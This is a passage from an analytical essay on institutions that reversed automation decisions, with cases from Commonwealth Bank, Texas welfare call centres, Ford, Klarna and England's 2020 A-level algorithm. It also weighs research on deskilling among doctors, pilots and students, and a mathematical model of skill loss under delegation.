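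The employees who answered the phones told their union that calls were increasing. Managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to take calls, according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because it said the bank refused to be open about its call volumes. On 21 August, four days before the next hearing, the bank withdrew the 45 cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles had not been redundant. It apologised and let the 45 employees stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy.

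The union had an interest in presenting the bot as a failure, and the bank's admission doesn't prove that it failed. By the union's own account, managers conceded only that they hadn't expected the increase in calls to last for months. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, it would have worked as the bank claimed, but staff would still have had 1,000 extra calls to answer. The bank may have misjudged demand rather than the technology.

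Retained staff can take work back from an automated system, and here they also knew from their own shifts that the bank's account was incomplete. The union gave them a way to challenge that account before a tribunal. A customer waiting in a queue could not have known whether calls were rising across the bank.

The bank could also undo the decision cheaply because it had not yet lost anyone. Some of the 45 had worked there for decades. But its statement did not withdraw the voice bot, so the bank reversed the redundancies and not necessarily any automation. The cuts were also small, at fewer than 2 per cent of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff.

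### Texas warns its staff before the launch

Texans who wanted food stamps, Medicaid or cash welfare used to visit a local office, where a state employee checked their income and circumstances. In June 2005 the Texas Health and Human Services Commission signed an $899 million contract with the consulting firm Accenture to run call centres instead and to maintain TIERS, the state's new software for determining eligibility and calculating benefits. The commission expected to save $646 million over five years, mostly by closing offices and employing fewer people. It had first planned to eliminate about 4,500 of more than 7,300 jobs, then reduced the number of cuts to about 2,900.

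State employees would still make the final decision on each application. The Texas Tribune reported that an earlier, more ambitious plan ended in the 1990s when President Clinton refused to waive federal rules requiring government employees to do much of this work. The Accenture contract moved work to private employees as well as to software, so it is better evidence of what happens when an agency loses experienced people than when it automates.

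Several organisations warned the commission that it was moving too fast. Mann reviewed thousands of pages of state documents for *What Hawkins Knew* and found that the federal Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees food stamps, had objected to "seemingly unrealistic time frames". Two independent audits reported serious problems. In December 2005 Accenture itself reported critical failures because a subcontractor's software could not exchange data with TIERS. Accenture proposed that its workers type everything in twice, and the commission accepted. The two also agreed to leave staffing, training and software compatibility out of Accenture's final readiness tests. A spokesperson told Mann that the commission had tested the omitted parts itself.

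By then the commission had already told thousands of its eligibility workers to expect to lose their jobs. It notified them in October 2005, three months before the launch. (Mann dates the notices to late 2006, which cannot be right, because the rollout had stopped by then.) Mann reports that more than 800 veteran workers took jobs elsewhere in state government and hundreds more left. Canada lost experience in a similar way when it dismissed pay advisers before its new payroll system was working.

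The commission said in July 2006 that it had not eliminated any jobs, so the announcement alone had driven people away. The Texas Health and Human Services Commission's *Health and Human Services Eligibility System Transition Plan* (2008) acknowledges that the expected cuts were a primary factor in that year's turnover. Across the state, 31.1 per cent of eligibility staff left in the fiscal year that ended in August 2006. The rate was 43.2 per cent in the Austin region, where the call centres started, and 15.3 per cent in El Paso. Austin also had a strong job market, so the call centres don't explain the whole difference.

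### Four months of call centres

Accenture began handling applications in Travis and Hays counties, around Austin, on 20 January 2006. By March some callers were waiting 45 minutes or longer, and about 44 per cent hung up before anyone answered. Benefit applications faxed to one number went to Seattle. Renewal letters dated 8 May gave a deadline of 15 April.

On 10 May, within four months of the launch, the commission halted the expansion and returned food stamp, cash welfare and adult Medicaid cases to staff in its local offices. Staff could take the work back because the call centres had covered only two counties, most eligibility workers had not left, and the rest of the state was still using the old process. Texas had kept this fallback unintentionally, but the offices now had fewer experienced people than before the announcement.

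The contract outlasted the call-centre experiment. In February 2007 the Texas Health and Human Services Commission's *Transforming Eligibility Services* (2007) proposed cutting the contract to $541 million, limiting Accenture to a supporting role and promising state workers no layoffs. The next month the commission began terminating the contract. According to the Texas Tribune, the state had paid Accenture $244 million.

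Texas took work back from a contractor but kept using its TIERS software to determine eligibility and calculate benefits. The Texas State Auditor's Office's *An Audit Report on The Health and Human Services Commission’s Texas Integrated* (2007) called the software cumbersome but found no significant errors in how it did either task.

### Bringing people back

The commission needed staff as soon as the cases came back. By the end of May 2006 it had hired about 1,050 temporary workers, and it paid bonuses to persuade others to stay. Most of the temporary workers lacked the experience of the permanent staff and took longer over each case, so the commission needed more than one recruit, on average, to replace each person who left.

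The commission's own figures differ from Mann's account that the state rehired thousands of workers. From January 2007 the commission gave regular jobs to 2,000 people who had been working on temporary terms, and it contacted retirees and former employees. Between September 2007 and January 2008 it hired 800 eligibility staff but lost 676, a net gain of 124. It still had to fill 734 posts to reach its target of 7,136, which would have taken about two and a half more years at that pace.

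The offices also lost about four months of work with each vacancy, one month to hire someone and three to train them. After training, the agency checked every case a new worker handled. The commission started recruiting ahead of expected departures to shorten the gap. But it was paying new workers an average of only $2,177 a month, and former employees who had found other state jobs had little reason to return.

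The commission had more success with supervisors. Some eligibility workers had been earning more than their supervisors through overtime, which discouraged the best of them from seeking promotion. The commission reclassified the supervisors' jobs and gave the most experienced ones a pay rise. Turnover among supervisors fell from 23.5 per cent in 2006 to 8.2 per cent in 2007, close to its historical rate, so an employer could prevent at least some of the losses by paying more.

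### How long Texas took to recover

Federal standards required Texas to process 95 per cent of food stamp applications on time, which for most meant within 30 days. The state managed almost 92 per cent in the 2006 fiscal year and less than 70 per cent in 2010, according to the Texas State Auditor's Office's *An Audit Report on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2010). Error rates also rose sharply. The Texas Tribune (December 2009) described a mother whose application had just succeeded after more than a year. She had applied shortly before the birth of her son, who was by then 14 months old.

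The recession that began in December 2007 explains part of the decline. The number of decisions the commission had to make each month rose by 46 per cent between 2006 and 2010, and AP reported that the auditor blamed rising demand, inexperienced staff and inefficient offices. But in December 2007, before most of that demand arrived, the commission was already processing only 84.4 per cent of applications within 30 days. If the commission and the auditor counted in the same way, about a third of the decline had happened by then.

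Inexperience is a likely cause of that earlier decline. The share of eligibility workers with less than three years' service rose from 4 per cent in 2004 to 23 per cent in 2007. TIERS also contributed, because workers took longer to process cases in it than in the old system, and too few of them knew how to use it. By 2010, 41 per cent of front-line workers had less than two years' experience, but the commission had hired some of them to deal with the recession, so by then the two explanations are hard to separate.

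Service eventually recovered. Every Texan's *Texans Applying for or Renewing SNAP and Medicaid Benefits Are Facing Major*, an advocacy group's account of later delays, describes on-time rates of 90 per cent or more as normal before the Covid-19 pandemic. The recovery must have come after the March 2010 audit, more than four years after the launch, which had lasted less than four months.

### Ford's veteran engineers

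Ford had expected AI tools to do more of its quality control than they could, and it had to look for experience both inside and outside the company. Over three years to mid-2026, it added about 350 veteran engineers, known internally as "gray beards", to work on vehicle quality. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that they included former employees and people from Ford's suppliers.

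Charles Poon, Ford's vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly believed that introducing AI and adjusting its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Some of its most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems, he said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. On this account, the departures weakened the automation because the tools were built without those engineers' knowledge of what to look for.

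Ford "brought back, hired or promoted" 350 engineers, according to GoAuto, so headlines about it rehiring 350 overstate what happened. The engineers it promoted already worked there, and Ford has not said that AI had displaced all the others. Ford also kept the AI. A spokesperson told AP (*If a company wants you back after AI-related job cuts*, 2026) that AI, together with the expertise of Ford's teams, had been an important part of the improvement in quality.

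Even so, some judgement returned to people. According to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, the veterans now lead mandatory quality reviews intended to catch faults during development instead of after a vehicle is built. They also mentor younger engineers. Ford's experience shows that an institution can restore human judgement without having kept everyone who had it. Ford could do this because there were still people with the right background among suppliers, retirees and its own lower ranks.

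### Klarna, IBM and the next generation of experts

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, also needed people again but did not give up AI. In 2025 it resumed recruiting customer service staff, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs. A spokesperson said it was hiring only "a small number" of highly skilled people for difficult and sensitive cases, according to ETV Bharat's *AI के भरोसे कंपनियों ने की छंटनी* (2026). Klarna's AI assistant continued to handle routine enquiries.

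This division of labour may be sensible, but it makes training harder. Customer service workers usually learn on simple enquiries before they handle difficult ones. If software answers all the simple ones, a company has to find people who learned the job elsewhere.

IBM has made a more general case for continuing to hire at entry level. Today's recruits become the experienced staff of a few years' time, so an employer that stops recruiting saves money now and later runs short of people in mid-career. (IBM's own record of reversal is thin. Information Age says in a single line that it rehired staff after AI had replaced much of its human resources division, but gives no number.)

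The Texas figures show how quickly such a shortage could develop. In the 2007 fiscal year, 22.3 per cent of eligibility staff left. An office that lost that share every year and hired no one would have 47 per cent of its original staff after three years and 28 per cent after five. At that rate, an institution that automates a job and keeps the old team in case the automation fails could lose most of that team within three years without dismissing anyone.

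Some evidence suggests that employers are recruiting fewer young people where AI can do more of the work. Stanford University research cited in UA.News' *19.1% of US workers asked to return after AI replacement* found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. AI may not have caused the gap, because the exposed occupations may have weakened for other reasons.

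As with other kinds of fallback, competition discourages spending on training, because a company that trains juniors may lose them to a rival that trained nobody. Recruiting juniors is also not enough. By 2010 Texas had many more beginners but far fewer people for them to learn from, because the number of senior advisers who acted as assistant supervisors had fallen from 733 to 441 in five years.

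### What workers want before they return

An employer that has let experienced people go may have to offer them more than their old job. In October 2026, SHL, which develops employment tests, published a survey of more than 1,000 workers in the United States and more than 1,000 in Britain, carried out by a market research firm that June and July. Only 6.6 per cent of the Americans would never return to a former employer, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked*. Nearly half would require a significant pay rise, 43 per cent would want written guarantees of job security, and 40 per cent would want to know exactly how the employer would use AI in their role. An apology or acknowledgement from the leadership was an important condition for 30 per cent.

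The answers were much the same among people who said an employer had already asked them back, with 51 per cent wanting a substantial pay rise and 42 per cent wanting written guarantees. Most respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and people who need a wage may settle for less. But the results suggest that Commonwealth Bank got its staff back on unusually easy terms because they had not yet left.

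SHL's headline result is much less believable. In its survey, 19.1 per cent of the Americans said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. About 160 million people work in the United States, so if the sample represented them, some 30 million would have had this experience. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted only about 176,000 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI from the start of 2025 up to October 2026. Announcements miss many dismissals, but are unlikely to miss 99 per cent of them. Respondents may have counted any change in their work that involved AI, or answered carelessly. The survey is a better guide to what workers would ask for than to how often employers ask them back.

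### What experienced people supplied

Managers who regret job cuts often mention the loss of unwritten knowledge, as many did in Robert Half's surveys. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told AP that organisations do not know all the work that goes into doing a job well, which makes it easy to automate the part in the job description and lose the rest. These accounts often come from people explaining their own mistakes, and they don't measure how much the missing knowledge was worth. The Texas record is more persuasive because it includes results. Food stamp rules are about as thoroughly documented as any job's, but after three months of training, recruits were still slower than the people they replaced.

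Experienced staff can also train others, so a few of them may be worth much more than the work they do themselves. Ford's 350 engineers were too few to inspect everything the company designs, which is presumably why Ford had them lead reviews and mentor younger colleagues. Texas lost many of the people who could have done the same. An institution that cannot afford to keep a whole department in reserve might do best to keep the people who could train a new one, though none of these employers deliberately tested that.

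Comparing the cases directly overstates how much time retaining staff saved, because much of the difference comes from scale. Commonwealth Bank restored its 45 jobs within weeks, while Ford spent three years assembling its engineers and Texas was still struggling after four years. But the bank only had to cancel a plan, whereas Texas was making about 191,000 food stamp decisions a month in 2006.

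The regions of Texas make a fairer comparison because they had the same employer and rules. The Dallas-Fort Worth, Houston and Austin regions were generally the slowest at processing applications, and in 2007 all three lost staff faster than the state average. The commission blamed their strong job markets, which made it hard to attract and keep workers. But the Beaumont region had the same turnover as Houston, 28.6 per cent, and was not among the slowest.

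## How long human skill lasts after the work is delegated

Experienced staff can lose their skill if they stop practising it, even if their institution keeps them. Researchers have looked for such losses among doctors who use AI to examine the bowel, airline pilots who rely on autopilots, and students who do their exercises with GPT-4. People seem to keep some skills for years with little practice, but other skills may weaken within months. None of these researchers followed people for years after they delegated a task and then had them resume it, so estimates of how long skill lasts depend heavily on a mathematical model.

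### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

Doctors perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. All 19 doctors in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still examined many patients without it.

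The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations they did without AI in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without it in the three months after. By this measure their skill fell by about a fifth, and the fall remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. That would be a change of habit, which might pass more quickly than a loss of ability.

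The doctors' circumstances also changed in ways unrelated to AI. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which may have had an unusually good three months beforehand.

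Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or the AI may have made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, and lists time trends, seasonal variation and a changing mix of patients as other possible explanations for the result. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of unaided skill need not be harmful. When software reliably spots growths, doctors may give less attention to scanning each image and more to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do next. That may be a good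 exchange while the software works, but a hospital that withdrew it would need the old skill back. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to the letter that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

### A Norwegian trial takes the AI away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a test much closer to a reversal. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

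The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse after AI than before it.

The trial found no deskilling, though it could have missed a modest amount. Among the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a true fall from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and their early training with AI may even have helped. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, reports that AI in early training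 improved trainees' later colonoscopies.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is withdrawn. If so, deskilling would be a smaller risk for a hospital that withdrew its software for good than the Polish figures suggest.

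### Pilots kept their hands better than their bearings

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, with and without different automated systems. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots' control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact, even though only two said they ever practised flying by hand with no computer guidance. When they flew this way during the arrival phase, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot.

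The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that accompanies manual flight. Without the navigation computer, they had to work out their position from radio beacons and charts, and only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. When the experimenters made every airspeed reading false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning sounded.

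Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that found the same pattern. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that pilots who had not flown for four months could still handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were. Assessing a benefit claim is more like navigating than steering, so much office work may depend on the kind of skill that fades faster.

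Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so some of the pilots may never have been good at recognising a false airspeed reading. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, which the researchers take as a sign that following along with the automation helps preserve skill. But inattentive pilots might make more errors even if they had kept their skills.

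### Students who never learned the skill

Using AI can also prevent people from acquiring a skill. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes an experiment from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 over four 90-minute sessions scored 17 per cent lower than a control group in an exam taken without it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did no worse than the control group.

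The 17 per cent gap that Park and colleagues count as skill lost is between two groups of students, so some or all of it could be learning that never took place. Missed learning is a greater danger to an institution's next generation of staff than to its current experts. The result for hints also suggests that how people use AI matters as much as how often they use it.

### A model of skill and delegation

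Park and colleagues built a model to predict how skill changes as people delegate more work. Capability, H, runs from 0 for no skill to 1 for full skill. Delegation, D, is the share of the work that people hand to AI. The model's main equation gives the rate at which capability changes over time:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign is learning. People learn faster when they do more of the work themselves (1 − D) and when they already know more (H), but they slow down as they approach mastery (1 − H). The learning rate is α, and ε is a small number, usually 0.01, that lets someone with no skill learn very slowly. The part after the minus sign is forgetting. People forget at rate β, in proportion to how much they know and how much they delegate.

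If people delegate everything, D equals 1 and the learning term disappears, leaving dH/dt = −βH. Skill after time t is then the starting level multiplied by exp(−βt). With β = 0.02 a week, exp(−0.24), or 79 per cent, of the original skill remains after 12 weeks, and half is gone after 0.693/β, or about 35 weeks. The table applies the same formula to each group for which Park and colleagues estimated β.

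| Group | Loss used to estimate β | β | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% after 4 sessions | 0.047 a session | 15 sessions |
| Doctors performing colonoscopies | 21% after 12 weeks | 0.02 a week | 35 weeks |
| Drivers and walkers using GPS | 30% after 36 months | 0.01 a month | 6 years |
| Airline pilots | 38% after 240 months | 0.002 a month | 29 years |

If these figures were right, a hospital would have months to reverse a decision to delegate colonoscopies before its doctors lost the skill, while an airline would have most of a pilot's career to do the same for flying.

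### Why the halving times are unreliable

Each β in the table comes from a single measured loss. A curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the curve has the right shape. Park and colleagues acknowledge this. The Polish doctors' detection rate might have dropped in the first few weeks and then levelled off, in which case they would never lose half their skill.

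The formula for full delegation also doesn't fit the Polish doctors, who performed 648 of their 1,382 later examinations (47 per cent) without AI. The estimated β already reflects that mixture. If forgetting is proportional to delegation, and we ignore learning as in the estimate, doctors who delegated every examination would lose half their skill in about 19 weeks instead of 35.

The figure for pilots, a 38 per cent fall in average skill, has even weaker support. Park and colleagues cite *Thoughts in flight* (2014), in which Casner and Schooler asked 18 pilots what they were thinking about as they flew and did not measure skill loss. The number matches the other simulator study, in which six of 16 pilots flew the wrong heading. Park and colleagues treat it as a fall in average skill by assuming that nearly all the pilots could once do the task.

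The estimate depends heavily on which task from the test is used. Seven of the 16 pilots misjudged where to abandon the landing, which would imply that pilots lose half their skill in 24 years. Only one failed to navigate to a radio beacon, which would imply that losing half takes 215 years. The estimate for GPS users is based on a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory, which alone doesn't show how much memory anyone lost.

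Park and colleagues also fitted the model to 102 national mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. That is a much better test of the curve's shape. But schools and populations changed in many other ways during that period, and people can use the internet without delegating any mathematics to it. The researchers accept that the fit does not establish cause.

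### Whether lost skill can come back

Park and colleagues claim that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. This follows from their assumption that learning requires existing skill. If ε is zero, someone who has lost all skill can never learn again, because the equation's learning term is also zero.

With ε at its usual 0.01 and α at 0.05 per time step, the paper gives a recovery time of about 2,000 steps from no skill to half of full skill after people stop delegating. But solving its own equation with D at zero gives ln(102) ÷ 0.0505, or about 92 steps, and elsewhere the paper reports a recovery time of 78. At the standard forgetting rate of 0.03, capability takes about 154 steps of full delegation to fall from 1 to 0.01. So in this model, people can regain half their skill faster than they lost nearly all of it.

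Recovery is unlikely in the model because of a second equation, in which people delegate more when AI outperforms them or when their peers delegate. People with little skill therefore have a strong incentive to keep using AI, and they never start practising. But an institution can remove that choice by withdrawing the system, or a court order could do so. The model therefore gives more reason to doubt that people will give up AI voluntarily than to doubt that they will relearn a task once they have to do it.

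The second equation also produces the paper's prediction of a sudden collapse. In simulations, average capability was 0.59 when the AI's capability was 0.85 on the same scale, and 0.16 when the AI's capability was 0.90. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. Like Sahoo's reversibility threshold, it comes from a simulation, and nobody has observed an institution crossing it.

### One person and a whole organisation

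People with no skill in a job learn it all the time from others who teach them. The assumption that learning requires existing skill therefore poorly describes a doctor who is out of practice but has capable colleagues. It better describes an organisation, or a whole profession, that has lost everyone who could teach. Ford could still find veterans elsewhere, and Texas could still train recruits, though it was short of senior advisers. Park and colleagues recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, which in their model would raise ε and speed up recovery.

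A team of ten people who have each lost a fifth of their skill can probably regain it with practice, but a team that has lost all its experts must first find a teacher. Both teams might have the same average capability a few months later, so a model that tracks only the average would not show the difference.

An organisation can also lose its knowledge through staff turnover long before individuals forget. At the Texas rate, half of an office's original staff would leave in under three years, compared with the 29 years it supposedly takes pilots to lose half their skill. But if the colonoscopy estimate were right, doctors would forget faster than the office staff left. An institution deciding how to protect its fallback would need to know whether it loses more skill through turnover or forgetting, because higher pay might retain staff without keeping them in practice.

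### Required practice as a remedy

One remedy is to require people to do some of the work without AI. Park and colleagues simulated several levels of required practice, with the AI's capability set at 0.9.

| Share of work done without AI | Average capability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The researchers recommend a 20 per cent requirement, or one day a week, because it preserves 92 per cent more capability than having no requirement. But so little capability remains without a requirement that, even at 20 per cent, people would have less than a third of full capability. That is well below 0.5, the researchers' own threshold for resilience, which only the 40 per cent requirement passes.

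Judging by the main equation, doing a fixed 20 per cent of the work could be even less effective. Leaving aside the tiny ε, learning is at most αH(1 − D) and forgetting is βHD, so people can maintain their skill only if α(1 − D) is greater than βD. At the standard values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, they must do more than 37.5 per cent of the work themselves. At 20 per cent, they would eventually lose almost all their skill. The simulations are more favourable, probably because delegation starts at about 10 per cent and takes time to build up. The required share depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast they forget, and Park and colleagues say researchers still need to measure both rates in randomised trials.

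Doctors at the Polish centres still did 47 per cent of examinations without AI, in effect a practice requirement, but their detection rate without AI fell. Either that much routine practice was not enough, or the fall had some other cause. The doctors may have needed feedback on what they had missed, which an ordinary examination without AI doesn't supply. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and checking performance with and without AI separately, since a hospital could otherwise require practice for years without discovering that it wasn't working.

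Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer, but its rules require less than Park and colleagues' one day in five. Under the American rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a pilot who has not flown for six months may no longer fly by instruments alone. That limit applies to time away from flying, so it does little about pilots who fly every week on autopilot. According to Park and colleagues, the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, has also issued safety alerts recommending more manual flying during the quieter parts of a flight, but without a fixed share of flying time.

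Pilots do some of this practice, but mostly the easier part. In the simulator study, 11 of the 16 said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to maintain their skills, but left on the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Two turned off both, and none practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer's route. Casner and colleagues submitted their article in December 2013, the year of the first alert, so these answers are little help in judging whether the recommendation changed anything.

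The pilots needed more practice at navigating and at diagnosing faulty instruments. More manual flying would mainly exercise the skill they had kept best. Familiar drills may not be enough, because seven of the 16 pilots had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training and handled the simulated failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few well-known failures, which would not prepare a pilot for an unfamiliar one.

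Practising without AI also lowers productivity, by about 20 per cent on the days it is not used, according to Park and colleagues. In medicine, it might harm patients if unaided doctors miss growths that the software would have caught. The size of that risk is uncertain, because randomised trials generally find that AI improves detection, while many observational studies find no benefit.

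## Records and manual procedures still on file

To take over a job from an automated system, skilled staff also need to know which cases are waiting, what the facts are and how to process them. Switching off the system can cut off all of that information, so an institution may be free to stop it but unable to replace it. Arkansas had to improvise assessments after a court stopped its formula, and Canada retired its old pay system before it knew that the new one worked. England, by contrast, had a replacement for its 2020 exam algorithm on file two months before anyone asked for one.

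### How the algorithm set A-level grades

The British government cancelled the summer exams on 18 March 2020 because of the coronavirus, and asked for grades that followed a similar pattern to other years. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved in each subject and to rank the students within each grade. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method that followed. For a large class, it came down to four steps:

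1. Take the school's past results in the subject.
2. Adjust them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. Treat the result as a forecast of how many students at the school would get each grade.
4. Hand out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

In an invented example, a school enters 20 students for history and its teachers give six of them an A. About 15 per cent of the school's history students got an A in past years, and this year's group had similar earlier results, so the forecast is three As. The three top-ranked students keep their As and the other three drop to a B. The teachers' grades mattered much more in small classes, where there were too few past results for a reliable forecast.

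Ofqual had good reason to adjust the teachers' grades. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had predicted how students would perform on a good day, and some schools were more optimistic than others. When Ofqual tested its approach on 2019 results, it predicted more than 90 per cent of grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a student can lose a university place because of a one-grade error. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias, accepts that adjusting for a school's history was reasonable but objects that the model tied students to their school's record in too much detail, when a grade is supposed to reflect individual achievement.

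The algorithm lowered 39.1 per cent (about 281,000) of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted and raised 2.2 per cent, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). About 177,000 students, 65 per cent of those taking A-levels, had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

### Four days to a substitute

Students received these grades on 13 August. On 17 August the authorities announced that each student would get the teachers' grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher. They could change course so quickly because the exam boards already held both sets of grades. Schools had submitted more than five million grades and rankings in early June, including those for the GCSE exams taken at 16. The withdrawal was slightly less complete than Johnson and colleagues describe, since 15,939 of the algorithm's A-level grades were higher than the teachers' and therefore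 stood.

This fallback was largely an accident of the algorithm's design. For large classes, the algorithm needed the teachers' rankings but made little use of their grades. If Ofqual had collected only rankings for those classes, ministers could still have scrapped the results in August, but they would have had to ask schools for hundreds of thousands of grades during the summer holidays, while universities were filling their places.

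The substitute was quick but inflated grades. The share of A-level entries graded A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points on 2019, compared with 2.4 points under the algorithm. The share graded B or above rose by 14.3 points. The increase at grade A was 22.1 points in music but 9.0 in mathematics, which made the new grades harder to compare across subjects. Ofqual had predicted large increases in its report on results day, so the authorities had an estimate of the inflation before they switched.

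Restoring teachers' grades also widened the gap between types of school at grade A and above. In 2019, 43.3 per cent of entries at independent schools and 21.9 per cent at sixth-form colleges earned an A or above, a gap of 21.4 points. The algorithm widened it to 26.7 points, partly because independent schools had more of the small classes in which teachers' grades stood. The final grades widened it further, to 28.9 points. One reason may be that more independent-school students were close enough to an A for generous marking to raise them to one. At grade C and above, sixth-form colleges gained more than independent schools. The reversal freed students from their school's past results, but it also brought back the differences between generous and strict teachers that Ofqual had been trying to remove.

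### Effects that outlived the algorithm

Ehsan, Singh and colleagues conducted 47 interviews over more than a year to study how the A-level grading algorithm had affected Bangladesh, one of many countries besides Britain where students take the exams. In *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), they found that removing the algorithm had not undone its effects on students, teachers and parents. Ehsan told Georgia Tech that just because algorithms are software "it doesn't mean there's an undo button there". The researchers use the term "algorithmic imprint" for the effects that remain on individuals, social relationships and the infrastructure people depend on.

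Interviews are good evidence of how people experienced the episode, but it is hard to use them to separate the effects of the algorithm from those of cancelled exams and a pandemic. The English data show more clearly how the original process shaped its replacement. Teachers had estimated grades for a process in which exam boards would adjust them, but the unadjusted estimates became most students' final results. These results therefore differed from what schools would have awarded if the government had asked them to set the final grades from the start.

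An automated system's risk scores and classifications can also remain in an organisation's files after the system has gone, and the staff who take over its work may treat them as facts. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls this "data debris". A caseworker who relies on these files could repeat the software's errors without using the software. To avoid this, an institution would need to keep the original evidence and mark which entries came from the system.

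The argument is plausible, but Frimpong offers little direct evidence for it. One of the paper's two cases is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it penalised women, and Frimpong acknowledges that there is no verified account of how the tool affected later hiring. The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. This case is much better documented, but the records mainly cover the harm to families and the slow compensation. In 2021 the government had paid fewer than half of the recognised victims.

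### Norsk Hydro runs on paper

Forced outages are a useful test of fallbacks because the owner doesn't choose them. An institution that knows it couldn't cope without a system is unlikely to withdraw it, so voluntary reversals probably overrepresent institutions with a good fallback. A cyberattack can hit any site, prepared or not. It is also a harsher test than most reversals, since it may disable email, printers and payroll as well as the system that staff must work without.

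On 19 March 2019, criminals used ransomware to attack Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Ransomware encrypts files to lock them until the victim pays. The company refused to pay and shut down its whole network to stop the ransomware spreading. Its computers managed orders and production and did not make decisions about people, so the case is evidence about substitution, not about how institutions notice bad decisions.

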